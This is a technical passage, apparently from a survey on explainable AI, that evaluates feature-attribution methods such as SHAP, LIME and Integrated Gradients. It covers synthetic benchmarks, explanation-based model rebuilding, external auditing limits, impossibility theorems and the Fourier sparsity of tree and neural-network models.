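Another approach is to generate artificial data from a known formula, train a model on it, and compare the attributions with the formula. Katakam built three such tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the interaction task, the classes have scores of x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄. After random noise is added, the class with the highest score becomes the label. Only x₀ to x₅ affect the label, and the other 14 features are noise.

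The planted attribution of a feature is the slope of the true score multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, rescaled so that the absolute values sum to 1. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five attribution methods, including the new AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG filters the gradients to keep the directions in which the model's output varies most across the training data, then multiplies them by the features' distances from their means. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the planted attributions and the share of total attribution it gave to noise features.

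| Method | Linear task: correlation | Linear task: share on noise | Interaction task: correlation | Interaction task: share on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.53 | 40% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |

In the interaction task, spreading the attribution evenly over all 20 features would put 70% of it on noise features, and LIME did only slightly better. But the low scores don't prove that the methods misdescribed the network. The formula generated the data, while the network is a separate function learned from a finite sample. The network matched every training label, including those that random noise had made wrong, but classified only 84% of new rows correctly. It may well have used the noise features to memorize the mislabelled rows. An attribution that gives weight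 to those features would then describe the network correctly, even though the formula doesn't use them.

Katakam recognizes the problem and scores only correctly classified rows, because the network may have used other features when it got the answer wrong. This helps, but a network can also reach the right answer by using the wrong features. AGOP-IxG's score might even be inflated as a result, since its filter removes weak directions, which would lower the weight on noise features whether or not the network used them.

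The planted answers also depend on the chosen definition of attribution. In Katakam's other nonlinear task, one class has the score sin(x₀) + x₁², and the features have mean 0 and variance 1. At x₁ = 1, the planted attribution for x₁ is the score's slope in x₁ (2) times the distance of x₁ from its mean (1), which is 2 before rescaling. The SHAP value is x₁² minus its average, or 1 − 1 = 0. So even exact SHAP values computed from the true formula would not match the planted answers, while AGOP-IxG has much the same form as those answers.

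*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises many tabular benchmarks for defining the truth independently of the model. One remedy is to write the model by hand instead of training it. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on such models, whose behaviour the designers know. A method that fails on one of them has a real fault, but passing is weaker evidence because hand-built models lack the accidental complexity of trained ones.

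### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, a reader should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn this idea into a score. For SHAP, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the SHAP values for a sample of training rows.
2. For each feature, sort the rows by the feature's value, divide them into 20 bins and average the SHAP values in each bin. This gives a curve from feature value to contribution.
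3. To predict the output for a new row, read each feature's contribution off its curve and add the contributions to a constant.
4. Compare these predictions with the model's outputs on held-out rows, using R².

They fit only the constant. A flexible learner could infer from the training data what the explanation left out, and the explanation would be wrongly credited with that information.

On 13 real datasets and four types of model, the SHAP curves had an average R² of 0.80 and LIME's had 0.54. Two methods that produce curves directly were in between. Accumulated local effects averaged 0.71, and partial dependence, which plots the model's average output as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data, averaged 0.70. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, so that the effect of a low income might be assigned to a high one. R² for SHAP fell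 to −0.42, worse than always predicting the average. When they rescaled each curve by a fitted factor, LIME's R² rose to 0.76, which suggests that many of its curves had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad explanation. In the worked example with outputs 1, −3, −1 and 3, the exact SHAP values of x₁ average −1 when x₁ is 0 and +1 when it is 1, while those of x₂ average 0 in both cases. The rebuilt model therefore returns −1 or +1 and ignores x₂. Its R² is 0.2 because the interaction between x₁ and x₂ accounts for four fifths of the original model's variance. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive approximation of the model, so any remaining error comes from interactions. SHAP was 0.005 worse than partial dependence in their simulations with independent features, but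 0.096 better on the real datasets, where features are correlated.

Some ways of turning SHAP values into predictions don't test the values. For example, one could add up the SHAP values of each training row and predict a new row's output by averaging the sums of similar rows. By completeness, the model's prediction determines each sum regardless of how the method divides it among the features, so made-up attributions with the right totals would predict equally well.

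Selbæk and Hammer also used AUC to compare the rebuilt models' predictions with the actual outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box models, average of four types | 0.917 |
| Spline additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
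| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The spline additive model is a sum of smooth curves, one per feature, so a reader can see everything it does by looking at the curves. Selbæk and Hammer think the results lean towards using a black box with explanations, since it is more accurate and its explanations convey nearly as much about the outcome as the spline model does. But the results can also justify choosing the spline model. The black box's AUC is only 0.017 higher on average, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the black box and the additive predictors to interactions, which additive explanations can't show. A bank that uses the black box with such explanations leaves unexplained the part of the model that justified using it. With the spline model, the bank would lose that small gain in AUC but have no explanation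 to validate. The loss will vary between datasets and would be larger where interactions are strong, as in GB1. Black boxes fitted to such data need explanations that include interaction terms, and these explanations can also be tested on fresh queries.

The same researchers then tested the metrics by damaging explanations, either adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, and counting how often each metric gave the intact version a better score.

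| Metric | Average over all types of damage | Shuffled curves only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 99.8% |
| R² of the rebuilt model | 97% | 99.5% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

On shuffled curves, infidelity did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Selbæk and Hammer explain that it mostly tests the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Random noise tends to inflate some features, which makes the explanation look more concentrated and improves its score. Because the test damaged curves, it favours metrics that work with curves, so small differences among the top metrics mean little. The failures of the lowest-scoring metrics are harder to excuse, and they matter because software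 packages often report these measures alongside faithfulness.

### Auditing from the outside

Most of these tests require querying the model on chosen inputs. A consumer group that collects refusal letters can't do this, because it has only the lender's decisions and the explanations that came with them. The lender may prefer explanations that make it look fair, and researchers have shown that models can be deliberately built so that explanation tools produce misleading explanations of them.

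*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such a group can establish. It treats an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. An example is "We refuse applicants with an income below $30,000 and a credit history under two years." The region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is to refuse them all. The explanation's local loss is the fraction of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree.

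The auditor picks a threshold γ for acceptable local loss and tries to estimate how many applicants received an explanation with loss at or above γ. The auditor has the decision and explanation for each of n applicants drawn at random from the population. The natural method is to take one applicant's explanation, find other applicants who fall in its region, and check whether the lender's decisions for them match the rule's predictions.

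This works only if other applicants fall in the region. A region's local mass is the fraction of the population inside it, and the locality λ of an explanation method is the smallest local mass among all its explanations. Despite the name, a low λ means the explanations are very local. If λ is one in a million, a sample of 100,000 applicants will usually contain nobody else in the smallest regions.

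The main theorem makes this precise. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the final estimate, and suppose both are below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3. Then for every auditing procedure there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ such that, if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

the audit gives an inaccurate estimate with probability at least 1/3. Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, the required sample is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so regions a tenth as large need about ten times as many applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of applicants proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't involve λ. The bound is therefore close to the best possible.

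The proof shows that pooling weak evidence from many regions, with one or two applicants in each, does not solve the problem. It constructs models for which a few points per region carry no information about the share of bad explanations.

Validating an explanation takes more applicants as the number of features rises, because the region each explanation covers shrinks. Suppose each condition in an explanation holds for half of applicants, independently of the others. Ten conditions then all hold for about one applicant in a thousand, and 30 for about one in a billion. Using only a few conditions could avoid this, but the rule may be inaccurate.

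Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that sometimes no explanation can be accurate and also cover much of the data. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. Each explanation consists of a ball around the point being explained and a flat boundary meant to separate the two answers inside the ball. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to do this. For a point on the outer sphere, every such explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is less than one point in a billion with 20 features.

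These results describe the worst case. A short rule about a table with few columns may cover thousands of applicants, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that such explanations can be auditable. But passing the audit wouldn't make an explanation trustworthy, since a provider can get zero loss by choosing a region that contains only the applicant, and that explanation just repeats the decision.

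A list of SHAP values specifies neither a region nor a rule, so SHAP falls outside the framework. SHAP explanations are still no easier to audit, because they contain no claim about other applicants that a consumer group could compare with the decisions those applicants received. Checking completeness wouldn't help much, since invented numbers can satisfy it too.

If the auditor can choose the queries, they can check a region by generating realistic applicants inside it and submitting them. About 740 queries are enough to estimate the rule's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The difficulty is knowing what realistic applicants in that region look like.

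Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study an auditor who can choose queries and wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on a particular feature, such as postcode. They assume that the provider answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the type of model. If the model is linear, the auditor can find out from a single counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input that would get the opposite decision. The difference between this input and the original is proportional to the model's weights, so if the postcode is the same in both, its weight is zero.

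For other models, Yadav and colleagues describe a simpler test in which the auditor submits random pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions, about 300 pairs will reveal one with 95% probability, regardless of how many other features the model has. The test doesn't rely on explanations, but the decisions must come from the model the lender actually uses.

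## What do attributions reveal about a model that could be anything?

In the worked example with two binary features, x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 at the input (0,0), even though changing x₁ to 1 lowers the output from 1 to −1. Two other models have the same SHAP values at that input (0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂). One is the simpler model (−1)^x₂, which ignores x₁. In the other, changing x₁ to 1 raises the output.

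| Model | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Effect of switching x₁ at (0,0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −(−1)^x₁ + 2(−1)^(x₁+x₂) | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 | −2 |
| (−1)^x₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1)^x₁ + 2(−1)^x₂ − 2(−1)^(x₁+x₂) | 1 | 3 | 1 | −5 | +2 |

The models differ in their interaction term. SHAP gives each of the two features half of that term's contribution, but switching either feature reverses the sign of the whole term. If the interaction contributes b at (0,0), switching x₁ changes the output by −2φ₁ − b, where φ₁ is x₁'s SHAP value. The attribution gives φ₁ but not b, so switching x₁ could change the output by any amount.

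### No better than guessing

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of methods has this weakness. It treats the reader of an attribution as someone testing a hypothesis about the model. For a loan applicant, the null hypothesis might be that a slightly higher income would lower the predicted risk, and the alternative that it would raise the risk. The reader applies a rule to the attribution, such as "reject the null hypothesis if income has a positive attribution". The rule may use the attributions of all the features and may involve a coin toss.

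A rule's sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that is true. Both are worst cases, taken over every model in the class that fits the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For these methods, every rule satisfies

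specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule has a better worst case than guessing.

The proof uses two models that have the same attribution, but one satisfies the null hypothesis and the other satisfies the alternative. Any rule based only on the attribution rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability q for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

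Such pairs are easy to build. Suppose two models each have one feature, the explained input is x = 1, the hypotheses concern values between 0.9 and 1.1, and the baseline is x = 0. Let both models return 0 at x = 1, with one rising through the interval and the other falling. Nothing restricts the models outside the interval, so let both return 5 at x = 0 and join the pieces with straight lines. A complete method must attribute 0 − 5 = −5 to the feature in both models. With more features, we can sum one such function per feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then explain each function separately, so we can choose each feature's local behaviour and attribution independently.

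The theorem assumes that the model class is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough for the construction above, and neural networks easily meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline distribution puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses concern, because the construction adjusts the model's outputs there. It therefore does not apply to an attribution that compares the applicant only with near-identical applicants.

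### A quadratic example

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can have the wrong sign even for simple polynomials, not just contrived models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, explained at x = 1, with a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The prediction is a − 1 and the average baseline output is 0.64a. Because there is only one feature, every complete method attributes the whole difference, 0.36a − 1, to it. The slope at x = 1, which determines the effect of a small change, is 2a − 1.

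| a | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 | Same sign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | −0.64 | 1 | no |
| 2 | −0.28 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5 | yes |

The signs disagree whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time. Predicting the slope's sign from the attribution's sign is therefore right 69.4% of the time, barely better than always answering "negative", which is right 69.1% of the time. The disagreement rate depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline at 0, the attribution is a − 1, and the signs disagree only 15% of the time.

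The attribution is correct in all of these cases. At a = 1, the value −0.64 means that the output at x = 1 is 0.64 below the baseline average. It is a mistake to read it as the effect of a small change in x. An attribution of −0.64 is compatible with any slope unless the reader knows the model's form. If the reader knows that the form is ax² − x, then −0.64 implies a = 1, which determines the slope exactly.

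### Trained networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on trained neural networks, because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often attributions fail on such models. They used two tasks in which a reader works from the attributions. The recourse task is to infer which way to change a feature to get a better output. The spurious-feature task is to infer whether the model's output responds to a given feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing.

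Plain gradients and LIME did better in some of the comparisons. This fits the theory, since neither method is complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Both also focus on the model's behaviour near the explained input, which is what the recourse task is about.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and querying the model about it. To learn whether an extra $5,000 of income would lower an applicant's predicted risk, an investigator can change the income and rerun the model. For a GB1 variant, 76 queries are enough to measure the effect of each possible single substitution at the four varied sites (19 alternatives at each). KernelSHAP samples more than 2,000 feature subsets to explain one prediction in the 80-column encoding, and it returns an average from which one can't recover the effect of a particular substitution.

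When several features may change together, the number of direct queries in Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. If an investigator tries ten values of each feature, one feature takes ten queries, three take a thousand and ten take ten billion. An investigator who needs only a rough proportion can use fewer, random queries, as in the audits described earlier, where the number of queries didn't depend on the number of features. But random queries can miss a rare combination that changes the output sharply, such as a triple of mutations that restores a protein's function. The answers to a few specific questions also don't describe the whole model.

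### What an explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns one kind of question at a time. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about a model's other outputs. They start from a class F of models that the reader considers possible, for example all decision trees. Two smaller classes follow from it:

- The prediction class contains every model in F that returns the observed prediction f(x₀) at the explained input x₀.
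- The explanation class contains every model in the prediction class that also has the observed explanation at x₀.

If the second class is smaller than the first, the explanation has ruled out some models, but they may not be of interest. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient at x₀ is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out only trees with a split exactly at x₀. Moving such a split by a small enough amount produces another tree with the same outputs on any finite dataset the reader might check.

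Günther and colleagues therefore compare the outputs that the two classes allow. Draw a random sample S of n inputs and consider every list of outputs that models in each class can produce on S. The explanation is informative for sample size n if

Pr[ outputs possible in the explanation class ⊊ outputs possible in the prediction class ] > 0

where ⊊ means that the first set lies inside the second and is smaller. In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes a pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. A method is informative for F if this holds for every model in F and almost every x₀ once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if it never holds, however large the sample.

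A model with one feature, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, illustrates the definition. The prediction at x₀ = 0.2 is 0 and the SHAP value is −0.5, so the average output must be 0.5. Suppose the reader also knows that the model is a tree with a single split, and wants to know its output at 0.6. If 0.2 and 0.6 are on the same side of the split, the output at 0.6 is also 0. If the split is between them, the output is constant above the split and must be between 0.625 and 1.25 for the average to be 0.5. The SHAP value is therefore informative, because it excludes outputs such as 0.4 that the prediction alone would have allowed.

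Now suppose the tree can have any number of splits. It can return 0 near 0.2, any number in a tiny interval around 0.6, and whatever values elsewhere bring the average to 0.5. We then can't infer anything about the output at 0.6 from the same SHAP value.

### Deep trees and shallow trees

Günther and colleagues prove that, for trees with several features, interventional SHAP values are fully uninformative if depth is unlimited and informative if depth has a known limit. Both results assume that the data have a positive density, which means that features vary continuously and every combination of values can occur.

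The proof for unlimited depth uses the fact that interventional SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. One can therefore alter the tree by putting a small box around each sampled point and assigning any output to each box. Outputs in another region, away from the boxes and from all inputs that share a value with x₀, can be changed to offset the resulting change in the average. The altered tree has the same prediction and SHAP values at x₀ as the original, but arbitrary outputs on the sample.

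Günther and colleagues prove the same result for models without interactions, which are sums of one-feature functions g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), if each function is a tree of unlimited depth. The SHAP value of feature j is then gⱼ at the explained input minus the average of gⱼ. If the first feature is income, we can change g₁ outside a small interval around the explained income and leave the other functions as they were. The sampled applicants all have different incomes, so g₁ can jump at each of them to produce any desired prediction, and a constant on the remaining incomes restores the average, which keeps the SHAP values the same. This is possible because the attribution only describes the curve's height at one income relative to its average, and a curve that may jump anywhere could have any height at a nearby income.

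A tree of depth K, by contrast, has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Günther and colleagues place sample points so that a tree needs all of its leaves to reproduce their outputs. The sample then almost completely determines the tree, so its average can't be adjusted by changing its outputs elsewhere. The SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the true average, so that average can be calculated from them and the prediction. Some choices of outputs on the sample force the tree's average above the true one, and the explanation then rules out every tree with those outputs. The proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values, so it doesn't show that their division among the features is informative.

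Limiting tree depth also isn't enough for an ensemble if the number of trees is unlimited. A sum of single-split trees can reproduce any additive model built from deeper one-feature trees, the class for which SHAP is fully uninformative. The limit has to apply to the complexity of the whole model. Shallow trees are also simple in that they have few Fourier terms on binary inputs.

For these rich classes, Günther and colleagues show that SHAP remains uninformative for any finite number of explained inputs, since one can alter the model away from all of them. This casts doubt on the common practice of averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discarding the feature if the result is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero at every real input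 and still affect the model's outputs there, if the model behaves suitably on impossible inputs. The paper recommends averaging over all combinations of the features' values, including ones absent from the data, and proves that a small result then does justify discarding the feature. In the worked example, x₁ has SHAP values of 0, 0, −2 and 2 at the four inputs, so its average absolute value of 1 shows that it matters despite the zeros.

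### What makes an explanation informative

Gradients did better than SHAP in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' comparisons, but they have the same limitation in Günther and colleagues' framework. A linear model's gradient is informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole model. But if someone adds ripples too small to noticeably change any output, the gradient at a point can take any value and becomes fully uninformative. The gradient at x₀ is informative about nearby inputs only if the slope changes slowly, and limiting how steep the model can be doesn't guarantee that.

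Some explanations are informative even for a very complex model because they describe its decisions across a whole region of inputs. If a counterfactual explanation is the closest input with the opposite decision, every closer input must get the original decision. Practical search algorithms find a close input without proving that it is the closest, so they establish only the model's decision at one more input.

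A provider can supply the missing claim separately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a statement of where an explanation holds. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutsche Marks. The card adds that this advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision. For SHAP, the proposed card presents several explanations so that a doctor can see how stable the values are, and it indicates whether they relate to the prediction in a usable way. SHAP values don't contain this information, so only someone who can analyse or query the model, such as the provider, can produce the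 card.

### Are interactions the real problem?

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, respond to the impossibility theorems by proving that SHAP passes every hypothesis test on a class of models exactly when no model in the class contains an interaction. As a practical check, they propose training an additive model on the same data. SHAP explanations of that dataset are generally trustworthy if the additive model easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, but not if it falls well short. They report that additive models, sometimes with pairwise terms, often perform as well as any other model on tabular data, but they found a large gap when the task was identifying birds in photographs.

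This is compatible with the result that SHAP is uninformative even for additive trees, because the two results concern different amounts of information. Enouen and Liu treat SHAP as a function that gives values at every input. For an additive model, these values trace out each feature's whole curve, and the curves determine everything about the model except its average output. A loan applicant receives the value at only one point on each curve. The quadratic ax² − x has only one feature and so no interactions, yet its attribution at a point could have the opposite sign to its slope there. To infer anything about a slightly higher income, the applicant also needs to know that the curve is smooth.

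Correlated features weaken the proposed check too. Enouen and Liu use the conditional rule for removing features, under which correlation creates interactions. They prove that some additive models then fall outside the class for which SHAP always succeeds. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model returns x₁. An additive model reproduces the output perfectly, but conditional SHAP still gives half the credit to x₂, which the model ignores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

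### Tables with categories, and proteins

Many of the constructions above rely on continuous features, which protein sequences don't have. In a real credit table, thousands of applicants may have the same type of housing, so a sample will contain inputs that share a value with x₀, and the proof for deep trees doesn't work as it stands.

In an additive model with a uniform background, a binary feature's attribution determines the effect of switching it, because the feature has only one other value. Switching feature j changes the output by exactly −2φⱼ. The attribution no longer determines the effect of a change if features interact, as the three models at the start of this section show, or if the feature has more than two values. For example, if a protein site doesn't interact with any other and alanine has a SHAP value of 0.5 there, alanine is 0.5 better than the average of the 20 amino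 acids. Valine could still be better than alanine, as long as some of the others are worse.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists several kinds of failure in Boolean classifiers, some of which appear in functions with no more than four variables. A relevant feature can have a SHAP value of zero, and an irrelevant one can have a non-zero value. A feature is "relevant" here if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. For example, suppose a function returns 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the input is (1,0). Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. With a uniform background, the SHAP value of x₂ is still −1/8, because x₂ = 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when x₁ is unknown. This would mislead someone who wants to know what guarantees the decision. But −1/8 is the correct average effect, so the example refutes the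 reading of SHAP values as measures of this kind of relevance, not their calculation.

SHAP is informative, in Günther and colleagues' formal sense, about functions on a finite grid, however complex they are. They prove this for continuous features divided into cells, where the function has one output per cell and the data can fall in any cell. The same argument applies to protein sequences if every sequence has some chance of appearing in the sample. The proof considers a sample that covers every cell except possibly the one being explained. This sample and the prediction together fix every output, and therefore the average output. The SHAP values also reveal the average, so they rule out any set of outputs with a different average.

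That is a very weak requirement. For GB1, the sample in this proof would contain all the other 159,999 variants, and for ten sites it would contain about 10¹³ sequences. An investigator with that much data would not need an explanation. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but "by no means sufficient".

The negative results of Günther and colleagues are also limited, because they count an explanation as uninformative if some model in the class could have produced any given outputs, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The class of all deep trees includes trees whose predictions jump wildly between neighbouring incomes. A lender's model may be nothing like them, but a refused applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether it is. Günther and colleagues accept that SHAP can be a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging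 code, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without excluding them.

If the model class is unrestricted, a model of the 13 binary features in the Entacmaea data has 8,192 unknown outputs, each of which could be any number. One prediction and its 13 SHAP values provide 14 numbers, and explaining another variant adds at most 13 more, because all the explanations share the same average output. With a uniform background, determining the model would therefore take at least 631 explanations. Calculating even one of them exactly, with no assumption about the model, requires querying all 8,192 variants.

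If the investigator knows that the model contains only single-feature and pairwise terms, it has 92 unknowns (one constant, 13 single-feature weights and 78 pairwise weights), and seven explanations could be enough to determine them. A model with no interactions has only 14, and a single explanation determines every output.

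## What does it mean for a model to be sparse?

To state an assumption such as "no interactions beyond pairs" precisely, we can write any function of n binary features as a sum of terms, one for each set S of features:

f(x) = Σ over S of c_S χ_S(x), where χ_S(x) = (−1)^(sum of xᵢ over the features in S)

There are 2ⁿ sets S, including the empty one, whose term is a constant. The function χ_S is +1 when an even number of the features in S equal 1, and −1 otherwise. The weights c_S are the Fourier coefficients, and each function has exactly one list of them. Each c_S is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs.

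The earlier worked example has outputs 1, −3, −1 and 3 at the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The coefficient of {1} is (1 − 3 + 1 − 3)/4 = −1, and the coefficient of {1,2} is (1 + 3 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2. The other two coefficients are zero, so the model is −χ₁ + 2χ₁₂.

Papers scale these coefficients differently. Gorji and colleagues put a factor of 1/√2ⁿ in front of the sum, which makes every coefficient √2ⁿ times larger. In their convention, the worked example has coefficients of −2 and 4.

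### Degree and k-sparsity

The terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different terms averages zero over all inputs. Flipping a feature that belongs to only one of the two sets reverses the sign of the product, so its values cancel in pairs. The average of f(x)² is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 + 4 = 5 in the worked example.

Because the terms are orthogonal, the mean squared error from dropping some of them is the sum of the squares of their coefficients. The best approximation with k terms therefore keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value.

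A function's degree is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. A function is k-sparse if at most k of its 2ⁿ coefficients are non-zero, and approximately k-sparse if k terms capture nearly all the variance. The worked example has degree 2 and is 2-sparse.

Low degree limits the number of terms, but the limit can be high. With the 80 columns of the GB1 encoding, a function of degree 2 can have up to 3,241 terms, and one of degree 3 can have up to 85,401. A function can also have few terms and a high degree. For example, χ_S, where S contains all 80 columns, is a single term of degree 80.

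Logical rules take more terms than one might expect. A binary feature x₁ equals ½(1 − χ₁), so "x₁ AND x₂" is the product

½(1 − χ₁) × ½(1 − χ₂) = ¼(1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂)

An AND of d features has 2ᵈ terms, all of the same size. A rule with three conditions has 8 terms, and a rule with ten has 1,024.

### Why tree models are sparse

A decision tree is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value multiplied by an AND of the conditions on the path to it. In a tree of depth d, each path has at most d conditions, so its AND expands into at most 2ᵈ Fourier terms, each of degree at most d. The tree has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so it has at most 2ᵈ × 2ᵈ = 4ᵈ terms. The Fourier expansion of a sum of trees is the sum of their expansions, so an ensemble of T trees has at most T × 4ᵈ terms, also of degree at most d.

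An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 has at most 100 × 64 = 6,400 terms. With 40 binary features, as in the SGEMM data on graphics processor settings, there are 2⁴⁰ possible terms, or about 1.1 trillion. The bound of 6,400 is loose because it counts sets shared by several leaves more than once. Counting each set once gives at most 22 terms for a tree of depth 3 and at most 2,101 for the ensemble.

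The number of terms a tree can have grows quickly with its depth. A tree of depth 10 can have about 350,000, and forests grown without a depth limit can contain deeper trees. But many of those terms may have tiny coefficients. When Gorji and colleagues expanded forests of depth 3 to 8, they discarded small coefficients while keeping at least 99.95% of the total squared weight.

Trees that split on numeric columns fit the same scheme if each threshold becomes a binary feature, such as "income above $30,000". Gorji and colleagues call this crude because it could create as many features as there are splits. It also allows impossible inputs, such as an income above $50,000 but not above $30,000.

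Sparsity depends on which output we expand. A logistic regression's log-odds are a weighted sum of its features, so they have degree 1 and at most n + 1 terms. Its predicted probability is a curved function of that sum and usually has interaction terms. If the log-odds are 2x₁ + 2x₂, the probability is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both. The second feature adds much less than the first, which gives a coefficient of −0.07 for {1,2}. Converting to probabilities also adds interactions to boosted trees used for classification, since the sum of the trees is normally the log-odds. An investigator who can query only probabilities can convert them to log-odds before looking for a sparse expansion.

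### Neural networks and spectral bias

A neural network's structure doesn't limit its number of terms the way a tree's depth does. The argument that networks are sparse relies instead on spectral bias, the tendency of training to favour simple functions. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learn slowly varying functions faster than rapidly varying ones. For binary inputs, low-degree functions are the counterpart of slowly varying ones.

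Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, give the theory for fully connected networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Before training, such a network is a random function. They prove that on binary inputs its Fourier coefficients are independent normal variables, and that the variance of c_S depends only on the number of features in S. If μₖ is the variance for sets of size k, then

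μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Similar inequalities apply during training. In this limit, gradient descent corrects each Fourier term separately, at a rate that also depends only on the size of the set and falls in the same pattern. The network therefore tends to learn an individual low-degree term sooner than a high-degree one. Gorji and colleagues conclude that a low-degree function can approximate a trained network, and that this function is sparse because low degree limits the number of terms.

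Yang and Salman call the inequalities a very weak form of simplicity bias. The inequalities compare individual terms, but there are many more terms of higher degree. With 128 features, there are 128 single-feature terms and 8,128 pairwise terms, so the pairwise terms can have more variance in total even if each has less than a single-feature term.

The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design. Yang and Salman studied networks with seven binary inputs. In networks with two hidden layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, the constant term accounted for over 80% of the expected squared output. In networks with 32 layers, large random weights and an S-shaped activation, all 64 odd-degree terms had equal variance and the even-degree terms vanished. The outputs of such a network are close to random noise, and no short list of terms can approximate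 them.

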